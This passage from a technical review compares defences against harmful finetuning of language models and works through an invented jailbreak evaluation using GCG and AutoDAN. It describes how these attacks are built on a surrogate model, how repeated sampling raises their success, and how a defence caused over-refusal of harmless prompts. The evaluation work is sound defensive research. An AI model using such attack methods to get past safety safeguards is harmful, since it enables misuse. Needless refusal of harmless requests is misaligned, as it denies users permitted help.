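Lisa dominates Vaccine in both studies, and also in Nguyen and colleagues' averages over four tasks, with a harmful score of 15.3% against 40.9% and a task score of 61.0% against 60.0%. Even SFT dominates Vaccine there, with a harmful score of 33.6% and a task score of 62.6%. Vaccine acts before finetuning, and Wu and colleagues point out that its designers didn't intend it for their setting, so its results may reflect how researchers use it more than the idea behind it.

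The studies disagree about SafeInstr. Lisa dominates it in Zhang and colleagues' tests, but in Wu and colleagues' averages SafeInstr has a better BLEURT score and is almost as safe. The disagreement is partly due to the model tested. Lisa was 3.5 points safer than SafeInstr on Llama-2, while SafeInstr was slightly safer on Vicuna and Qwen. A developer choosing between the two would need to test them on the model they plan to finetune.

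In both papers, the new method dominates every published competing method, but Wu and colleagues ran the competing methods at default settings. Settings matter for SAP, whose BLEURT score on Llama-2 ranged from 0.497 to 0.523 across nine combinations of learning rate and strength. At the low end, it would have scored below Lisa's 0.499.

Over five classification and reasoning tasks, SAP had a higher average accuracy than SFT (70.1% against 69.3%), but it was less accurate on two of them, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a text) and SST2 (film reviews). On SST2, its accuracy was 93.8%, compared with 95.9% for SFT. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a plausible ending, SaLoRA did slightly better than SAP on both measures, with an accuracy of 39.8% against 38.9% and a harmful score of 27.3% against 27.6%.

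### Accuracy and jailbreak resistance in the same model

All the harmful scores in these comparisons come from plain requests, so they don't show how much accuracy a developer gives up for resistance to GCG or AutoDAN. To measure that trade-off, the evaluator needs the task score and the attack success rate from the same finetuned model.

Zhang and colleagues report attack success rates and ROUGE-1 scores from separate experiments, but both used Llama finetuned on database code for five epochs. With SPF, GCG succeeded 5.2% of the time and AutoDAN 0.5%, while the ROUGE-1 score was 0.980, compared with 0.983 for SFT. The aligned model scored 0.264, so SPF kept more than 99% of SFT's gain. The drops in score for Mistral and Qwen were similarly small, at 0.005 and 0.001.

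If the jailbreak results are right, SPF made Llama much harder to attack with almost no loss in task performance. But a wrong query can still score well on word overlap, and neither the task score nor the harmful score would show whether the model refuses harmless requests more often. The two scores are also only one point on the trade-off curve between harmfulness and task performance, and SPF's jailbreak tests don't include a comparable pair of scores for any other defence.

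### Is the trade-off inherent?

Researchers disagree about whether making a model safer has to reduce its accuracy. Wu and colleagues claim that SAP involves no trade-off. They suggest that perturbing the hidden states makes training more robust, much as varied training data would, and can even improve the task score. Their average BLEURT scores on Alpaca fit this, at 0.519 for SAP and 0.516 for SFT. But the difference is only 0.003, and SAP's average varied by the same amount, from 0.518 to 0.521, when only the random sample of safety examples changed.

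The claim also fails in one of the paper's own tests. When 5% of the training data was harmful, Llama-2 scored 0.501 with SAP and 0.516 with SFT, so SAP lost about a fifth of the gain in task accuracy. With more harmful data, the two scored about the same. A fair but much narrower claim would be that SAP causes no measurable loss of accuracy on benign Alpaca data.

Nguyen and colleagues' results look like stronger evidence against a trade-off. On GSM8K, Llama-2 reached 15.1% with Antibody and 10.9% with SFT. Antibody's protection from harmful examples can't be the main reason, because it also led on clean data, by 15.8% to 12.2%. Its alignment stage probably prepared the model better to learn maths. Since the Booster models kept improving as the dataset grew, the SFT model may also have been far from the accuracy it could reach with more training. SFT is therefore not always an upper limit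 on accuracy, and beating it in one setting doesn't prove that making a model safer doesn't reduce its accuracy.

Antibody's parts show a trade-off between harmfulness and accuracy. With only the special alignment stage, the model had a harmful score of 13.0% and an accuracy of 16.0%. Adding the example weights lowered the harmful score to 4.4% but also lowered accuracy to 13.8%. The refusal term then recovered some, but not all, of the lost accuracy.

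Zhang and colleagues found a trade-off in several earlier defences and blame the way those defences combine their goals. Such methods minimise a weighted sum of two losses:

α · L_safety + (1 − α) · L_task

The best value of α differed between tasks. A wide range of values improved the task score for database code with little loss of safety, but only a narrow range did so for maths, and some tasks' ranges hardly overlapped. A vendor therefore can't choose one value for all customers. The paper's description of the experiment says that raising α improves task performance and weakens safety, which contradicts its formula. One of the two must have the labels reversed, but the best value depends on the task either way.

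The proposed alternative, SPF, removes a few directions from the gradient with little loss of accuracy on maths and database code. The larger losses at higher k suggest a limit, because protecting more directions will start to remove ones that are useful for the task.

All these accuracy figures can miss over-refusal. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), who introduced SafeInstr in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, found that adding a few hundred safety examples made models much safer without noticeably lowering their scores on standard benchmarks. With too many safety examples, however, the models refused harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. SPF is less likely to cause this problem because it uses only one safety example and doesn't train the model to give the refusal in it, but the extra refusals in SPF's models mean the problem can't be ruled out.

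Whether the trade-off is inherent probably depends on the task. Solving a maths problem or classifying a news article never requires the model to help with a crime, so in principle it can learn these tasks and refuse as before. But a company that finetunes a model to help its security staff analyse malware wants some answers that a judge would label harmful, so refusing less is part of learning the task. The comparisons above used maths, database code, classification and general instructions, where preserving safety should reduce task accuracy the least.

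## A complete test, worked through with numbers

The evaluation in this section and all its results are invented, but the datasets, running times and statistical methods are real. A developer has finetuned a public chat model with eight billion parameters on GSM8K, using a new defence. The developer wants to offer the model on a website as a maths tutor and claims that it "resists jailbreaks from users without access to its weights".

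### A claim that can fail

No result could refute the claim in this form, because the developer could call any success rate resistance. It also covers every jailbreak such a user might try, which is more than any test can. The evaluator and the developer therefore agree on four conditions:

1. The evaluator sends each harmful request in three forms: unchanged, with a GCG suffix, and inside an AutoDAN prompt. The defended model gives at least one harmful response to fewer than 20% of the requests.
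2. This percentage is at least 20 points lower than for the SFT model.
3. Maths accuracy is no more than two points below that of the SFT model.
4. The defended model's refusal rate on harmless requests is at most five points above the aligned model's.

For the first two conditions, the whole 95% confidence interval has to fall within the limit. Otherwise, a developer could test very few requests and pass by chance. The limits are judgements about what a maths tutor needs, so both sides have to set them before anyone sees a result.

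The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) likewise advises third-party evaluators to define in advance what they are measuring and what they leave out. It doesn't cover red-team testing, but the advice applies just as well here. This claim leaves out attacks such as PAIR, so a pass wouldn't show whether the model resists a user who keeps rewording a refused request.

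### The test grid

The aligned, SFT and defended models each go through four tests.

| Test | What each model receives | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 100 harmful requests, unchanged | Measures refusals without an attack |
| Transferred GCG | The same requests with suffixes optimised on a surrogate | Tests the claim |
| Transferred AutoDAN | The same requests in prompts optimised on the surrogate | Tests the claim |
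| White-box GCG | Requests with suffixes optimised on the model itself | Helps explain a low transfer rate |

The surrogate is a second SFT model, trained with a different random seed. An outsider could build one because the parent model and GSM8K are both public. The aligned model is the parent, so using the parent as the surrogate would turn the aligned model's transfer test into a direct attack.

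The evaluator draws the 100 requests at random from HEx-PHI and reads them before using them, because requests labelled "harmful" may not be. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined ten "harmful" political requests that Chu and colleagues had used. They found that answering only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were harmless.

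### What to fix before the first result

The SFT and defended models have the same training except for the defence. All three models use the same chat template, system prompt, sampling settings and maximum response length, which match the website's. The HarmBench classifier judges every response. White-box GCG has the same budget on each model.

The written plan also specifies the judge and the number of responses per request, because either can decide the result. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on 50 AdvBench requests. AutoDAN's success rate on Vicuna was 100% when judged by refusal-phrase matching, 64% by a Qwen3 model following StrongREJECT's instructions, and 4% by a finetuned classifier.

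They also changed the number of attempts for two other attacks on Vicuna, the DeepInception template and an attack that keeps rewording the request. At first, the rewording attack won by 64% to 32%. When they gave DeepInception five responses instead of one and cut the rewording attack from five parallel searches to one, DeepInception won by 66% to 16%. They ran each experiment only once, but differences this large give researchers a lot of room to choose a convenient set-up after seeing the results.

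The plan names condition 2 as the main comparison. If the evaluator tested every pair of models on every row and reported whichever differences were significant, some would probably be due to chance.

### What the test costs

A standard GCG run evaluates 256,000 candidates per request. White-box GCG on 100 requests and three models therefore needs

256,000 × 100 × 3 = 76.8 million evaluations.

The surrogate needs its own search, which adds 25.6 million candidate evaluations. Zhao and colleagues measured 9.2 seconds per step for Llama-2-7b-chat on one A100. At that speed, each search over 100 requests takes 128 hours, so the three white-box searches take 16 days and the surrogate search takes another five. At the faster speed they measured for Vicuna, the total would be 11 days instead of 21. AutoDAN runs on the surrogate alone, so it adds only about 20 hours at the speed Liu and colleagues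 reported.

The evaluator also wants to know whether the result depends on the finetuning seed, so the developer trains the SFT and defended models three times each. With the aligned model, that makes seven models. White-box GCG on all seven would take 37 days, so it is the first thing to cut. The evaluator can limit the white-box searches to the first seed and still test every model on the transferred prompts, which already exist and require only one response each per model.

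The evaluator next cuts the white-box test to a random 50 requests, which saves eight days and still leaves enough requests to notice a large difference. Reducing the number of steps would save as much time, but it could make the defended model look safer than it is, so the evaluator keeps all 500 steps.

The remaining searches take about 340 GPU-hours. Each request has its own search, so eight GPUs could finish them in under two days.

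### How much 100 requests can show

Suppose an attack succeeds on 5 of 100 requests. The usual 95% interval, p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/N), runs from 0.7% to 9.3%. With no successes, it runs from 0% to 0%, as if the evaluator had proved that the attack never works. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, found in simulations with 100 test items that this interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval:

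(p + z²/2N ± z · √(p(1 − p)/N + z²/4N²)) / (1 + z²/N), with z = 1.96

The 95% Wilson interval is 2.2% to 11.2% for 5 successes in 100, and 0% to 3.7% for none. Two models with true rates of 3% and 10% could therefore both produce 5 successes.

Distinguishing a rate of 5% from one of 10% takes many more requests. If each model got different requests, the evaluator would need about 435 per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, but HEx-PHI has only 330.

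Testing both models on the same requests reduces the number of requests needed, because some requests are easy to jailbreak on any model and others are hard. A paired test uses only the requests on which the models differ. Suppose an attack breaks both models on 4% of requests, only the SFT model on 6%, and only the defended model on 1%. The attack's success rate is still 10% on the SFT model and 5% on the defended model, but about 220 requests are now enough.

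With 100 requests, this pattern would give six that break only the SFT model and one that breaks only the defended model. If the defence made no difference, each of these seven requests would be equally likely to break either model. McNemar's test calculates how often chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven. Its mid-p version, which counts half the probability of the observed split, gives 0.07, so the evaluator couldn't rule out chance.

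Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends this version after simulating evaluations with 15 to 100 items. For the size of a paired difference, he recommends the Bonett-Price interval. If b requests break only the SFT model and c only the defended one, the interval is

p₁ − p₂ ± 1.96 · √((p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²) / (N + 2)), with p₁ = (b + 1)/(N + 2) and p₂ = (c + 1)/(N + 2)

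He strongly advises against bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the results at random, for evaluations with fewer than 100 items. For paired yes-or-no results, none of the bootstrap methods he tried produced intervals that contained the true value the intended 95% of the time, even with 100 items.

All these intervals describe the uncertainty from choosing these requests instead of others, but they don't include the variation between training runs. A developer who claims that a method works needs to account for that variation, though one who sells a single finished model can ignore it. Sampling several responses from the same model doesn't measure it because, as Nguyen, Menon and colleagues point out, those responses aren't repeats of the whole procedure.

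### Repeated attempts and combined attacks

If each attempt has an independent probability p of success, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

At p = 1%, this is 60% after 90 attempts. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues measured the effect on Llama-2-7B-Chat by sending 50 harmful requests without any jailbreak. With one response per request, their Qwen3 judge found no harmful answers. With 100 responses per request, it found at least one for half of the requests. In an informal check by hand, the figure was about 42%, so judge errors probably explain only a small part of the increase.

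Success rates are therefore comparable only if the attacks had the same number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison on Llama-2-13B-chat in which GCG scored 31% with one response per request, and a method that varies the sampling settings scored 89% with 392. They also sent Chu and colleagues' questions unchanged to Llama-2-7B-chat, 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the questions got at least one response that the judge counted as a success. The best jailbreak in Chu and colleagues' study had scored 88%, with a slightly different judge.

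The formula needs a separate p for each request. In their experiments, the average success rate for a single response stayed near 20% over most sampling settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, more requests had a small chance of success instead of almost none, and those small chances add up over many attempts.

Condition 1 combines different attacks instead of repeating one. The share of requests broken by at least one attack can't be lower than the rate for the best single attack or higher than the sum of all the rates. The evaluator needs each attack's result on every request to calculate the exact share. The combination also gives the attacker three responses per request, so a fair baseline is the plain request sent three times.

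### Results that look good

On the surrogate, 58 of the 100 GCG prompts and 66 of the AutoDAN prompts succeeded, so there was plenty to transfer. The first results, in percent, are:

| | Aligned | SFT | Defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, one response | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| Plain request, any of three responses | 4 | 11 | 3 |
| Transferred GCG | 22 | 31 | 5 |
| Transferred AutoDAN | 30 | 40 | 9 |
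| At least one of the three forms | 38 | 52 | 11 |
| Maths accuracy | 76 | 84 | 83 |

For 11 requests, the defended model gave a harmful response to at least one form of the request (Wilson interval 6% to 19%). This result narrowly meets condition 1. Reporting only the most successful single attack would have given a rate of 9%.

Ten requests jailbroke both finetuned models, 42 jailbroke only the SFT model and one jailbroke only the defended model. The Bonett-Price interval for the difference is 30 to 50 points, above the 20-point threshold in condition 2. The defended model's maths accuracy is one point lower than the SFT model's, so condition 3 holds too.

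The other two defended models, trained with different seeds, scored 12% and 8%. The average over the three is 10.3%, which would be an impressive result if testing stopped here. The 95% interval for the method's average on these 100 requests is 5% to 16%. Three seeds are too few to measure the variation precisely, but nothing suggests that the first model's score was unusually low.

### Three checks that change the verdict

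White-box GCG succeeded on 28 of 50 requests (56%) with the SFT model and 25 of 50 (50%) with the defended model. It succeeded on seven requests only with the SFT model and on four only with the defended model. The interval for the difference runs from a success rate 8 points higher on the defended model to one 19 points lower. The test is too small to exclude a moderate benefit from the defence, but the 6-point drop is much smaller than the drop in the transfer results, where the defence cut GCG's success rate from 31% to 5%.

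Most of that reduction therefore seems to depend on the attacker using an undefended surrogate. Users of the website can't run white-box GCG, so the result doesn't break any of the four conditions, though it changes what meeting them shows. If the developer publishes the defence, an outsider can apply it to the public parent, finetune that model on GSM8K and prepare prompts on a much closer surrogate. The evaluator could test this by optimising prompts on the second defended model and sending them to the first. Until then, the result supports only a claim about prompts from ordinary SFT models.

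The next check is **over-refusal**. The aligned model refused 15 of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts (6%), the SFT model 10 (4%) and the defended model 55 (22%). The defended model's rate is 16 points above the aligned model's, which exceeds the five points condition 4 allows. The defence has made the model more likely to refuse prompts in general, a change that did not show up in maths accuracy. This probably also helps it refuse transferred prompts.

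The last step is to check the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both give harmful responses half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. The SFT and defended models therefore need separate human labels.

Two people, who don't know which model wrote which response, read all the responses to the 11 requests that the judge counted as broken on the defended model. They agree with the judge on ten. They also read the responses to a random 40 of the other 89 requests and find harmful help for five of them, mostly in answers that open with a refusal and then supply the information anyway. The corrected rate is

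10% + 89% × 5/40 ≈ 21%

This is above the 20% limit, though the rate could be from 15% to 33% given the uncertainty from the 40 sampled requests alone. For the SFT model, they confirm 49 of the 52 broken requests and find harmful help for two of 40 others, so its rate barely changes, to 51%. The gap between the models shrinks from 41 points to 30, and a confidence interval that includes the labelling uncertainty extends below 20 points.

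The evaluator rejects the claim. Condition 4 clearly fails, and the evidence no longer establishes conditions 1 and 2. The developer can still say that prompts prepared on an SFT model jailbroke the defended model on roughly a fifth of requests instead of half, as long as the same sentence mentions the refusals of harmless requests.

### What a report must disclose

Published guidance agrees on most of what readers need to check such a verdict. The most detailed list for jailbreak tests is by Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, and Chouldechova and colleagues add requirements for comparing success rates. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announces draft guidance from the US standards institute that covers an evaluation from its objectives to its reporting. Applied to a finetuning defence, the common core is:

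- the claim, the definition of a harmful response, and whether percentages count responses or requests
- the requests, their source and the rule for choosing them
- the model versions, finetuning settings and seeds, chat template, system prompt and sampling settings
- for each attack, the code version, the access it had, the surrogate, the budget, the stopping rule and the number of responses per request
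- the judge's version, instructions and threshold, with its error rates for each model and each attack
- the outcome for every request, including failed runs, along with a baseline that allows the same number of attempts
- confidence intervals, and the variation between complete runs
- every change to the plan after the first results, with the reason for it

The same report should include maths accuracy and the refusal rate on harmless requests for all three models. Other researchers need the optimised prompts and harmful responses to check the work, but publishing them would give working jailbreaks to anyone who wants them. The evaluator can publish the outcome for each request and share the prompts and responses only with researchers who ask to audit the result.
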